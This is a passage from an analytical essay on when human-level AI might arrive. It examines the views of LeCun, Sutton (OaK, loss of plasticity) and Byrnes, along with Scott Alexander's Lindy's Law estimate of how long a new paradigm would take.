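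In 2024 LeCun said that human-level AI would take at least a decade, which means 2034 or later. Fortune reported in November 2025 that he had also said world models might take about a decade to mature. Both estimates fit the range of the mid-2030s to the 2040s that Sarma and colleagues give for targeted changes of architecture. But "at least a decade" is only a lower bound, so it is also consistent with a much later date, such as 2080. The 2034 bound is still earlier than the median date of 2047 in the 2023 survey of researchers, so LeCun's reputation as a sceptic comes more from his view of LLMs than from his dates.

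LeCun dislikes the term AGI. He has instead used "advanced machine intelligence" for systems that learn world models from their senses, remember, reason, plan, and are safe by design. More recently he has preferred "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", because he thinks the true mark of intelligence is solving new problems without having been trained on them. By that standard, the 3-SAT algorithm that a Claude model found should be some evidence of intelligence, because it contradicted the widely assumed Exponential Time Hypothesis.

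## Sutton's proposal to learn from experience instead of human text

Richard Sutton also thinks LLMs have the wrong foundation. He would replace human text as the main source of knowledge with a system's own experience, meaning what it senses, what it does and what happens next, rather than with recorded video. The system would keep learning for as long as it is in use, whereas a network's weights are now usually fixed before release. Sutton would still use neural networks and reinforcement learning.

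### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton's reasons go back to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay that many of his opponents admire. In it, he looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Researchers build in what they know because it helps straight away, but then computing power gets much cheaper, and a simpler method that can exploit it overtakes theirs.

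In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion by searching through enormous numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed programs that looked for edges.

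Supporters of scaling LLMs cite the essay because pretraining seems to fit it. Nobody programs in any grammar, and the results improve with more computation. When Patel raised this in *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton agreed about the computation but said that LLMs are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects LLMs to run out of internet data and systems that can get more data from experience to surpass them. At MIT in May 2026 he was more tentative, saying "we just have to see" whether this happens, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

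The history in the essay only partly supports this prediction. In speech and vision, the methods that beat hand-written rules still learned from recordings and pictures that people had collected and labelled. The clearest example of a system doing better without human data is in Go, where AlphaZero, which learned only by playing itself, was stronger than its predecessor AlphaGo, which started from human games. But a Go program has the exact rules and can easily play millions of games, which isn't true of most work.

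Go also shows the risk of forecasting from trends. In *Creating Human-level AI*, a set of slides from around 2014, Sutton extrapolated the steady improvement of Go programs to a computer world champion in 2025. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. The forecast was nine years too late because the trend came from programs that relied on search, and researchers then added deep learning.

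### A world too big to learn in advance

In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his former student Javed base their case for continual learning on what they call the big world hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. Even the two largest AI systems couldn't fully model each other. Every agent therefore has to rely on approximations, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in. Sutton and Javed argue that an agent has to keep learning as it works, because no training set can include everything it will need to know, such as what a particular client will want next month.

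Sutton calls synthetic data, which developers generate to supplement human data, "a big mistake" because any program that generates a world will generate one much simpler than the real one. The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that their engineers had to keep repairing the simulator when it failed to match real roads, and that an agent should learn its own simulator and repair it from experience.

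This is a good argument for learning on the job, but it doesn't show that the learning has to change a network's weights. The agents that did well on ARC-AGI-3 adapted to new games by keeping notes. Javed accepts that some knowledge can stay in an LLM's context, the text it is currently working with. His best example of learning that context might not provide is that of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. They have to replace a skill that the rest of their walking depended on, and it is hard to see how notes could do that.

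### How OaK would invent its own goals

Sutton proposes a design called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) presents it as his answer to an industry that has "lost its way". OaK builds on a standard agent with four parts. Perception works out the current situation, a policy chooses what to do, a value function predicts how much reward will follow, and a transition model predicts the consequences of actions.

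The value function learns by temporal-difference learning, a technique Sutton developed in the 1980s. It compares successive predictions:

error = reward just received + new prediction − old prediction

Suppose a chess program estimates that it has a 50% chance of winning, then takes a piece and raises its estimate to 60%. It has received no reward yet, so the error is 0 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Because the error is positive, the program reinforces the move before the game ends. Sutton thinks the same process could guide an agent through a project whose reward comes only after ten years, such as building a company.

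OaK's main addition is a loop in which the agent sets problems for itself. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* lists the loop's five steps. A baby playing with a rattle, much like the one in a video Sutton showed at MIT, illustrates them.

1. **Feature.** The agent picks out something in its experience, such as the rattle's sound.
2. **Subtask.** It sets itself the problem of making the sound happen again.
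3. **Option.** It learns a way of behaving that solves the problem, including when to stop.
4. **Model.** It learns what usually happens when it uses that option.
5. **Planning.** It uses these predictions to choose between options.

The results provide material for new features, and the loop starts again. Nobody decides in advance which abstractions the agent should have.

Options could make planning much easier. V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot system built on LeCun's ideas, needed people to supply intermediate goals for its 18-step tasks. With ten choices at every step, such a task has 10^18 possible plans. If the agent instead chose among ten options that each lasted six steps, it would make three choices and have 1,000 plans to consider. LeCun also wants planning at several levels, but OaK is more specific about where the levels come from.

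Sutton told Sequoia Capital that AI has no examples of a system that learns a model and then plans with it, though he suspected somebody could find a counterexample. Google DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play Atari and board games, is a counterexample, and so is V-JEPA 2-AC. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself, is easier to defend, but OaK hasn't done it at scale either. Sutton said at MIT that he couldn't show large examples of OaK, mainly because it needs reliable continual learning and "we don't have it yet".

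### Networks that stop learning

A network that keeps training can suffer from catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning destroys old knowledge, or loss of plasticity, in which the network gradually becomes unable to learn new things. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, tested for loss of plasticity in a 2024 Nature paper, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*.

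Their first experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They paired its 1,000 categories to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and then tested it on 200 others. The tasks didn't get harder, so falling scores would mean the network was getting worse at learning.

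The second experiment used CIFAR-100, another image collection. The network started with five categories and received five more at a time until it had 100. At each stage the researchers compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same categories. In the third experiment, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to walk using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that developers have also used on LLMs. The floor's friction changed every 2 million steps in one version and stayed the same in another.

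| Experiment | Standard training | With continual backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pairs | Up to 88% correct at first, but close to or below a linear network by task 2,000 | Kept its ability to learn over 5,000 tasks |
| CIFAR-100 | Better than a new network at first, but 5% less accurate by the end | No loss |
| Ant, changing friction | Good for 2 million steps, then worse and worse | Little or no loss |
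| Ant, constant friction | Improved for 3 million steps, but failed every attempt after 20 million | Still improving at 50 million |

By task 2,000, the deep network had lost its entire advantage over a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Many of the deep network's units had become dormant or nearly identical to one another.

Continual backpropagation is a small change to backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how to adjust each weight. A network starts with random weights, and that variety gives the training algorithm something to work with, but training gradually uses it up. Continual backpropagation restores some of it by resetting the units that contribute least. After each update it recalculates every unit's usefulness as

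usefulness = 0.99 × old usefulness + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if its outgoing weights are small. When the algorithm resets a unit, it assigns new random incoming weights and sets the outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't initially change the network's output. The new unit would then have the lowest score, so the algorithm protects it from another reset for a fixed number of updates. In a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 1 in 100,000, the algorithm resets only one unit about every 200 updates.

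Dohare and colleagues write that only methods that keep injecting variety preserve plasticity indefinitely. But in their own ImageNet experiments, the network also kept improving over 5,000 tasks with L2 regularisation, a common technique that pulls all weights towards zero and adds no randomness. The standard CIFAR-100 system used L2 regularisation too, but still lost plasticity. In the ant experiments, continual backpropagation alone was too sensitive to its settings, so the researchers had to combine it with a little L2 regularisation.

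It is also uncertain how much of this applies to LLMs. The researchers couldn't test one, because a systematic study would have needed thousands of times as much computation as training a single network. In an experiment on handwritten digits that needed less computation, larger networks lost less plasticity than smaller ones, though even the largest lost some.

The experiments provide little evidence about forgetting. In the CIFAR-100 test, the network kept training on the old categories, and in the ImageNet test, no one later checked whether it could still tell cats from houses. A network could pass both tests and still forget most of what it learned while in use.

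### From plasticity to forgetting

*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites several explanations for the loss of plasticity. One is spectral collapse, in which the error becomes almost flat in most directions and no longer indicates which way to adjust the weights. Another is churn, in which an update meant for one example changes the network's outputs for others.

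Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". He would combine the resets with a separate step size for every weight, which sets how far one error can move that weight. If two weights have step sizes of 0.1 and 0.0001, the same error moves the first a thousand times as far. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would leave old knowledge almost untouched.

The network has to learn these step sizes too. IDBD, an algorithm Sutton published in 1992, increases a weight's step size when successive corrections push it in the same direction and reduces it when they cancel out. A weight attached to random noise gets pushed up and down about equally often, so it soon almost stops moving. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* (2026) reports that Sutton and Javed have extended this to neural networks as NetworkIDBD. In their tests, it learned the real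 pattern in noisy data when standard training fit the noise. This is useful for learning from raw experience, but an agent that remembers a year of work would require much more.

### Oak Lab and its 20 watts

NetworkIDBD was the first published research from Oak Lab, the company Sutton and Javed announced in July 2026 after leaving John Carmack's Keen Technologies. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton said that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "a thorough reworking". The Nature paper had reached a milder conclusion, that loss of plasticity "is not intrinsic to deep learning" and that a simple change could prevent it. If the rest of the programme also consists of simple changes, LLM developers could adopt them, and Sutton's restart would become an extension of existing methods.

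Oak Lab hopes eventually to build a trillion-parameter agent that can learn and plan as events unfold while using only 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed says this is impossible with current technology, since storing a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts, but he thinks it could be possible in five to ten years. Sutton's supporting calculation assumes that efficiency doubles every 18 months, which is a tenfold gain over five years and a hundredfold gain over ten. To reach 20 watts in five years, the agent would have to run on 200 watts today, and to reach it in ten years, on 2,000.

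This date isn't a forecast of human-level AI, because a system could match people while using a megawatt, or run on 20 watts and be no more intelligent than a squirrel.

Sutton told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language was "a small veneer on the surface". On the 2026 podcast he gave LLMs more credit, calling them an amazing scientific breakthrough that covered "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He gave no method for measuring this. Like the answers Hanson collected from specialists, the figure doesn't show how long the rest would take, and the rest might depend on one missing algorithm or on dozens.

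David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project and is another of Sutton's former students, published a paper with Sutton in 2025 arguing that AI was entering an "era of experience". *The Era of Experience* (2025), a set of notes on a talk by Sutton, describes an era of simulation, then one of human data, in which the quality of the data limits the systems, and now one of experience. Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, which *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战* (钟, 2026) describes as pursuing a similar reinforcement learning approach. Two companies are now testing the general idea, but OaK itself depends mostly on Oak Lab. Javed plans to start small and grow slowly, at first to "maybe a handful or two or three" people, because everyone they hire has to come to share their view and not everyone does.

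### Throwing away the library

The obvious objection is that human text is the easiest way to acquire knowledge. An agent that started without it would have to rediscover arithmetic before it could do anything like the mathematics of autumn 2026. Patel gave the example of hunting seals in the Arctic, which takes so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders.

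Gathering experience is also slow outside simulations. The ant's performance rose for about 3 million steps before collapsing. A real robot taking 20 steps a second would need about 42 hours of continuous walking to take that many, whereas people adjust to an icy pavement within a few paces.

One of Sutton's answers is that only the first agent would need to learn from scratch, because developers could copy it and let each copy continue learning from there. He thinks this would save far more than learning from people does. Copying would spread the cost of training the first agent, but somebody would still have to train it, and nobody has shown that experience alone can make an agent as capable as a good LLM.

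Sutton also answers that human knowledge and learning can be combined in principle, but that in practice researchers get attached to the knowledge and neglect the learning. He admits that he is speculating about the psychology. Javed makes a stronger argument that a new kind of algorithm will almost certainly perform worse than LLMs at first, and that companies that depend on selling LLMs can't let their products get worse, even temporarily.

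Sutton's most fundamental answer is that imitation has no standard of success. He argues that because an LLM in pretraining learns what a person would say, it gets no feedback on whether saying it was a good idea. In his view, no action counts as right without a goal, so there is nothing for prior knowledge to be about.

That describes pretraining well, but developers now follow it with reinforcement learning, which supplies a goal. Patel pointed out that a model trained this way had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because the rules for getting from one step of a proof to the next are known in advance, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. This fits the record of 2026, when AI advanced fastest on tasks where a program could check the answers. The record fits less well with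 his claim in June that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own output. Four months later a Claude model found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm. He could still say that proof gives mathematicians an independent test of success that most fields lack, but that would only be a reason to doubt that LLMs can make discoveries in those other fields.

By 2026 the disagreement about human data had also narrowed. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers could do "as much pre-training as we want", and that the big disagreement was over whether learning should stop afterwards. He counted autocomplete in the code editor Cursor as a case of continual learning, because the company updates the model's weights from its users' behaviour. But he objected that it needs data from thousands of people at once, so no single user can teach it anything specific.

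Javed doesn't think anyone could add the new algorithms to a finished LLM, because a network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else. A company would have to train a new model from the beginning. On that version of the proposal, a fresh start would replace the training algorithm and today's trained models, but the company could use the same text, chips and probably much of the same software.

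### One in four by 2030

In his slides from around 2014, Sutton gave human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040, and a 10% chance of never arriving. When he won the Turing Award in March 2025, he gave the same odds for 2030 and 2040, according to BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*.

By repeating his odds of 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040 eleven years later, Sutton implied that he had become slightly more optimistic, unless he was simply repeating a familiar estimate. Suppose 10 of his original 25 percentage points had covered the years before 2025. Once those years had passed without human-level AI, the chance by 2030 should have fallen to 15/90, or 17%, and the chance by 2040 to 40/90, or 44%.

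Sutton has called LLMs a dead end, but his median forecast of 2040 is seven years earlier than the median of researchers surveyed in 2023. In the formula for combining the two routes, his *s* is close to zero, so nearly all of his 25% for 2030 must come from *r*, the chance that a replacement arrives in time. He mostly justifies his dates by the falling price of computing power. But he founded Oak Lab because he thinks the algorithms are inadequate, and cheaper computing power won't necessarily improve them.

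The 2030 figure looks high given how far Sutton's own programme has got. In 2022 he and his colleagues at the University of Alberta published the Alberta Plan, a twelve-step research plan. Step two is continual deep learning, and Sutton hopes to have a much better version of it "in the next couple years". If he succeeds in 2028, about two years will remain to build an agent that discovers its own abstractions, plans with them and reaches human level.

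## Byrnes's case for a new algorithm modelled on the brain

LeCun and Sutton have founded companies to build what they think should replace LLMs. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, also expects a replacement, but he hopes it takes a long time to find because he thinks nobody yet knows how to make it safe. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that human-level AI will come from a learning algorithm like the brain's, which neuroscientists and AI researchers have not yet worked out. He guesses it will arrive in 5 to 25 years. Once it does anything impressive, he expects AI far beyond human ability within about two more years.

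### One design for every job

Byrnes's evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he thinks they all run much the same learning algorithm, starting from random connections. Even if the cortex is less uniform than that, the argument can still apply to the whole brain, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome. One commenter on the post estimated that the part coding for the brain is about a megabyte. Evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people, yet people went on to invent farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which they had evolved for.

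Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that LLMs don't have it. An AI that had it would not need a development project for each new job. A person learning to control an unfamiliar robot by remote improves within hours, without anyone redesigning their brain. By contrast, Byrnes expects developers who want an LLM to run a restaurant to collect emails and files from successful restaurateurs, or to build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in, though human owners need neither.

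This is a good argument that such an algorithm exists and that its description is fairly short. It is much weaker evidence about how long the search will take, because even something short can be hard to find, as a 20-character password can be, though it takes up only 20 bytes.

### How far imitation goes

The other half of Byrnes's case is that LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human text. If one phrase tends to follow another in the training data, pretraining makes the model produce the second after the first. By contrast, a person who hears something baffling says "huh?" instead of learning to repeat it. Imitation quickly gives a system impressive abilities, but Byrnes thinks they are limited to roughly what people already know.

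He contrasts this with Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without having grown up with a grammatical language. He says an LLM trained on no grammatical text would never produce any. A commenter responded with a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which simulated agents developed words with interpretable meanings from scratch. Byrnes replied that those agents were not LLMs and did not imitate anyone. His point about imitation therefore stands, but the agents were ordinary neural networks, so the experiment suggests that inventing a simple language doesn't require an undiscovered algorithm.

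Developers now follow pretraining with a lot of reinforcement learning, but in a February 2026 interview Byrnes argued that this adds surprisingly little. He cited research finding that a model's first answer after this training was usually among the answers it would have given in 1,000 tries beforehand. Picking one answer out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information (2^10 is 1,024), whereas he credits pretraining with hundreds or thousands of bits. He wasn't sure how far to trust studies from outside the big AI companies.

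Even if the figure is right, 10 bits can matter a lot. Suppose a project consists of ten such problems in a row, whose answers can't be checked until the end. A model that needs 1,000 tries at each problem would get all ten right about once in 10^30 attempts, while a model that gets each right on the first try would succeed every time.

### A long search and a short finish

Byrnes considers the timing of the discovery unpredictable. Once the new kind of AI is doing something that LLMs can't, he expects the remaining work to take 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas *AI 2027* forecasts millions of person-years for the same progress with LLMs. He puts the calendar time at zero to two years and doesn't rule out that a single training run could make all the remaining progress.

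One reason is that Byrnes expects training to need very little computing power. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that training human-level AI would take a thousandth of that or less. One consumer graphics card could do this, though it might need many months. Researchers would more likely use ten or so data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks.

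He also compares the new algorithm to AlphaZero, which learned without human games to copy. Getting such a system to the level of a skilled person takes a lot of work, but a system that got there by itself can keep improving. If researchers got stuck, they could search some 100,000 neuroscience papers for how the brain solves the problem, and those papers would make much more sense once the researchers understood the main idea.

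One commenter thought Byrnes was leaving out upbringing. The commenter wrote that a human brain needs 5 to 15 years with patient adults before it can do anything like science, and that nobody has heard of a brilliant feral child. Byrnes agreed that somebody would have to supply a training environment but didn't expect it to be difficult. He suggested existing simulations where the system could move around and stack blocks, plus free access to the internet, especially YouTube.

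If Byrnes is right, most of the usual measures of progress would miss progress towards the new algorithm. In the February interview he compared LLMs to aeroplanes and the new algorithm to a rocket. A new heat-shield tile is progress towards a rocket, but it doesn't improve any aeroplane, so people who judge it by that standard will ignore it. METR's time horizons could keep rising, or stop, without giving any information about the new algorithm. This makes the theory very hard to test, because it predicts that the evidence will look unimpressive until a year or two before the end.

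Byrnes's estimate of "probably 5 to 25 years" dates from June 2025, so it covers 2030 to 2050. He answers people who find 2030 too early by pointing out that developers took only five years to get from the first LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4, even though they had to build huge data centres and train a generation of experts on the way. For those who find 2050 too late, he says the state of current research makes him doubt that anyone will succeed in under five years. He does not rule out a shorter or longer wait.

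He doesn't say how likely the range is. If he put 80% on it, spread evenly, and 10% on each side, he would be giving the new algorithm a 30% chance within ten years, which is high for someone who expects existing methods to fail.

### The price of a lifetime

A commenter who shared Byrnes's doubts about LLMs drew the opposite conclusion about timing. The commenter argued that neuroscience is an old field, and neuroscientists still haven't found the brain's core algorithm, "if that's even a thing". In the commenter's view, people expect AGI soon only because LLMs have succeeded, and if LLMs stall, there is no particular reason to expect something much better within 5 or 10 years.

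Another commenter gave the best answer, which is that computation is getting cheaper. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. That much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the commenter expected it to cost about $30,000 five years later. For most of the history of neuroscience nobody could have tested a theory of the cortex at full size, but soon a university department will be able to.

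Estimates of a lifetime's computation vary. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* explains that the figure behind Cotra's lifetime anchor, 10^24 operations, comes from 10^15 operations a second for 10^9 seconds, or about 30 years. The table applies the commenter's prices to several amounts of training.

| Training run | Operations | Cost in 2025 | Cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of GPT-4, Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10^22 | $13,000 | $2,000 |
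| A human lifetime, commenter's figure | 3 × 10^23 | $200,000 | $30,000 |
| A human lifetime, Cotra's starting figure | 10^24 | $670,000 | $100,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | $13 million | $2 million |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor, after allowing for inefficient engineers | 10^28 | $6.7 billion | $1 billion |

The fall from $200,000 to $30,000 assumes that prices halve about every 22 months. If they halved every two and a half years, as Cotra expected, the 2030 price would be $50,000, which hardly changes the argument.

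Cheap runs matter because most experiments fail. A group with $3 million could afford 15 lifetime-sized runs in 2025 and 100 in 2030. Falling prices let more people try, but organizations with large budgets have been able to afford such runs for six years. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about as much computation as one of them.

The commenter thought these reasons alone shouldn't take anyone above about 25% for AGI within ten years, and said their own figure would be about 20% if progress on LLMs fizzled. The sceptic had asked why a lifetime was the right comparison when the brain's design also took all of evolution to produce. The commenter gave the comparison with evolution some weight too, but less, because evolution is so inefficient. By the end, the sceptic wasn't sure the two of them disagreed.

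### Why nobody has found it

One objection to Byrnes's case is that, with so much money on offer, somebody would surely have found a far better algorithm by now if one existed. Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions rarely turn up many years after they become possible. He lists a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. None of these is much like AI. No industry, for example, was spending billions of dollars a year to develop wheeled suitcases.

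Byrnes's better example is the Riemann hypothesis, which in June 2025 had resisted mathematicians for well over a century despite a $1 million prize. He argued that a problem can stay unsolved because it is hard, and that the solution may still turn out to be simple. Seventeen months later, a mathematician and an LLM proved the hypothesis. The example still shows that a famous problem can stay open for a long time, but it now also suggests that LLMs might help solve one. Byrnes had expected LLMs to help find the new algorithm only in the way that Google or a programming library helps. If they can do more, the wait could be shorter than he thinks, although a search for a learning algorithm has no proof checker to confirm success.

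### Twenty parts or one

Another commenter doubted that the brain has a single secret. Evolution keeps a change only if it helps at the time, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many improvements that were each useful alone. The genome has plenty of room for 20, and if there were that many, researchers might find a few and get an AI that matched an unskilled worker or was very expensive to run, then spend years finding the rest.

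One reply was that copying a machine is different from developing it gradually. Engineers developed the modern steam engine from cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. Byrnes answered that LLMs would already do everything a half-finished version could do, and do it better, so nobody would find it impressive. The final stretch he predicts is therefore short partly because he measures it from the point where the new algorithm becomes impressive. The better LLMs get, the closer to completion a new algorithm has to be before it can beat them.

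Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, made the most detailed case against the sudden finish. He noted that the core of a modern LLM would fit in a 30-page guide, but LLMs still took years of research to reach their current level. He expects weaker versions of any new algorithm to come first, probably mixed with LLMs and running on enormous clusters. He thinks somebody would use a much larger cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman system on a graphics card. He also questioned the comparison with AlphaZero, estimating that going from a skilled Go player to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

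How much a 300-fold increase matters depends on the starting cost. If a human-level run costs $13,000, as Byrnes's guess implies, 300 times as much is $4 million, which a start-up could pay. If human level takes the 10^28 operations of Cotra's anchor, 300 times as much is $2 trillion. Byrnes bases his low figure on what he thinks the brain computes, and in the interview he declined to describe the algorithm in detail because he doesn't want to help anyone build it. His position is consistent, but it means outsiders can't check the assumption that most affects his estimate.

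Human-level AI wouldn't necessarily arrive later under Greenblatt's version. An algorithm a thousand times less efficient than the brain would need 3 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $200 million at 2025 prices. The largest AI companies could easily afford that, so they might reach human level before anyone had made the algorithm efficient, which would give more warning than Byrnes expects.

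### The transformer's equals

If better designs existed, one might expect the many attempts to improve on the transformer to have produced signs of them. A commenter listed four alternatives (RWKV, xLSTM, Mamba and Based) that match the transformer without clearly beating it, and concluded that they share a bottleneck and that most of the gains come from scale. The commenter also cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex".

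The four results are weaker evidence than they look, because they all come from network designs that learn to predict text by the usual adjustment of weights, while Byrnes is proposing a different way of learning. Another commenter replied that the bottleneck could lie in that whole approach. Design also makes some difference within the approach, since *Foom & Doom 1* cites a 2020 comparison in which transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, improved along different curves as they grew.

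Millidge's view is a more serious challenge to Byrnes's case, because if the cortex already works much like an LLM, the missing piece must be elsewhere. A commenter who had modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deeper in the brain, suspected that the cortex and the transformer both build a large predictive model of the world, and that LLMs lack an equivalent of the regions beneath the cortex. Human-level AI would then extend existing methods by adding parts to an LLM. Byrnes instead expects it to use fairly ordinary reinforcement learning on top of a much better way of learning about the world, because he thinks developers already know the brain's other techniques, such as temporal-difference learning, and use them where they help.

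Another reader saw a conflict with Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, because Byrnes seemed to expect progress to come from insight rather than computing power. Byrnes replied that the brain's algorithm would also be a general method that learns from data, and that Sutton himself is trying to invent new methods of this kind.

### After the coding agents

In February 2026, three months after Claude Opus 4.5 changed what programmers thought of coding agents, Byrnes had not yet installed one. He believed the reports, though, and accepted that he would probably have been surprised by how much LLMs could do. He had also stopped saying that they would plateau. He now says that LLMs will keep improving, as chess programs keep getting better at chess, but will never match people in some respects. He gave no new dates, and he left his estimate of 5 to 25 years unchanged when he added a note to the post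 in July.

He attributed the agents' success to the vast amount of code online and the billions of dollars that companies spend on specialised training data. As a counterexample, he imagined spending a year inventing a strange programming language and keeping it off the internet. He guessed that Claude Code would be worse at using it than he was. Nobody seems to have tried this, but later results suggest that his guess may be wrong. By September, GPT-6 Astra could work out the rules of unfamiliar games, and in October a Claude model found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm, which was not in any model's training data.

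Byrnes also makes a more demanding version of the argument, which these results don't address. Over thousands of years, people built mathematics, science and the world economy without outside training data. He doubts that millions of LLMs, sealed in a data centre for as long, could do the same, because they would have to retain each new idea in order to build on it. Notes would eventually overflow a model's working memory, and training a model on its own unedited output wouldn't improve it, since it already predicts that output as well as possible. Training it only on its conclusions might work for a while, but he expects the model to absorb its own mistakes and get steadily worse.

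One reader objected that a company could have the models run experiments and consult people, then train only on results that held up. This should work best in mathematics, because a proof checker can filter out mistakes before the model learns from them.

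## How long it would take to find a replacement

LeCun, Sutton and Byrnes all expect something to replace LLMs, but each estimates when mostly from personal judgement. In May 2026, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tried to estimate the wait from a general rule instead. He was answering a popular argument that LLMs can never become AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far off to worry about. He disputed the last step without contesting the claim about LLMs.

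He relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a while will probably last about as long again. He applies it to the time since the last advance as big as the one AGI supposedly needs. LLMs are nine years old and deep learning is sixteen, so he expects an advance as big as LLMs to take about another nine years and one as big as deep learning about another sixteen.

### Deriving the rule

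Suppose advances of a given size come at irregular intervals, and nobody knows how long the intervals usually are. Today falls between the last advance and the next one. If we have no reason to think it falls early or late in that gap, every position is equally likely.

Let *a* be the number of years since the last advance. For the next one to come within *t* years, the whole gap can be at most *a* + *t* years long, so at least *a* / (*a* + *t*) of it must already have passed. Since every position is equally likely, the chance of that is 1 − *a* / (*a* + *t*), which simplifies to

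*t* / (*a* + *t*)

For an advance as big as LLMs, *a* is 9, so the chance of it arriving is 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 9/18, or 50%, within nine. For one as big as deep learning, the chance is 25% within about five years and 50% within about sixteen. For an LLM-sized advance, there is a 10% chance that the wait is under one year and a 10% chance that it is over 81 years.

Alexander concludes that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should still expect a 25% chance of finding one within three to five years, which he says is about as long as believers in LLMs expect AGI to take. This compares the time by which doubters should see a 25% chance with the believers' central estimate. By his rule, the doubters' central estimate is nine to sixteen years, so they should still expect AGI considerably later than believers do. But a 25% chance is enough to support his main point, that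 needing a new paradigm is no reason to ignore AGI.

### Which advance to count from

The result depends heavily on which landmark is used. The next table applies the rule to five of the six dates on Alexander's evolutionary tree, though he calculated only the LLM and deep learning rows himself.

| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within ten years |
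|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that reason before answering, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Transformers and LLMs, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Networks with several layers, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |
| First neural networks, 1950s | about 70 | 23 years | 70 years | 13% |

Which row to use depends on how much one thinks is missing. Using the bottom row means assuming that AGI needs an idea as basic as the neural network. People also disagree about how big past advances were. Mike Knoop of ARC Prize thinks reasoning systems were an advance comparable to the transformer. If he is right, the last transformer-sized advance came in 2024, and the 25% point moves from three years to eight months. Tillman (2026) gives this ranking some support by arguing that extra computation at answer time has probably sped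 up AI progress in general.

Eight months is hard to believe, though. Someone using the rule in 1969, two years after networks with several layers appeared, would have given even odds of a comparable advance by 1971, but the next one on Alexander's list came in 2010. The rule always gives its highest probabilities just after an advance, when forecasters know the least about how long the gap will be.

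Past data can't test the rule either. In any gap that eventually ends, a forecaster who keeps naming the 25% point will be wrong for the first three-quarters of the gap and right for the last quarter. Between 1967 and 2010, that forecaster would have been wrong until about 1999 and right from then on. The arithmetic guarantees that the forecasts would come true 25% of the time for any series of events.

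### A first-trial probability of 100%

Davidson's formula for AGI, *m* / (*X* − 1 + *n* + *m*), becomes Alexander's rule when *X* is 1, which means a first-trial probability of 100%. Davidson thought even 50% was far too high. Counting from 2017, his central value gives a 3% chance of AGI in the next ten years, while Alexander's rule gives a 53% chance of another advance as big as LLMs.

Some of this difference is justified. The isolated forecaster in Davidson's Open Philanthropy report knows only that AGI has never arrived, so the method has to begin with an imaginary success. Alexander is forecasting a kind of event that has already happened, so he can use the transformer as a real success.

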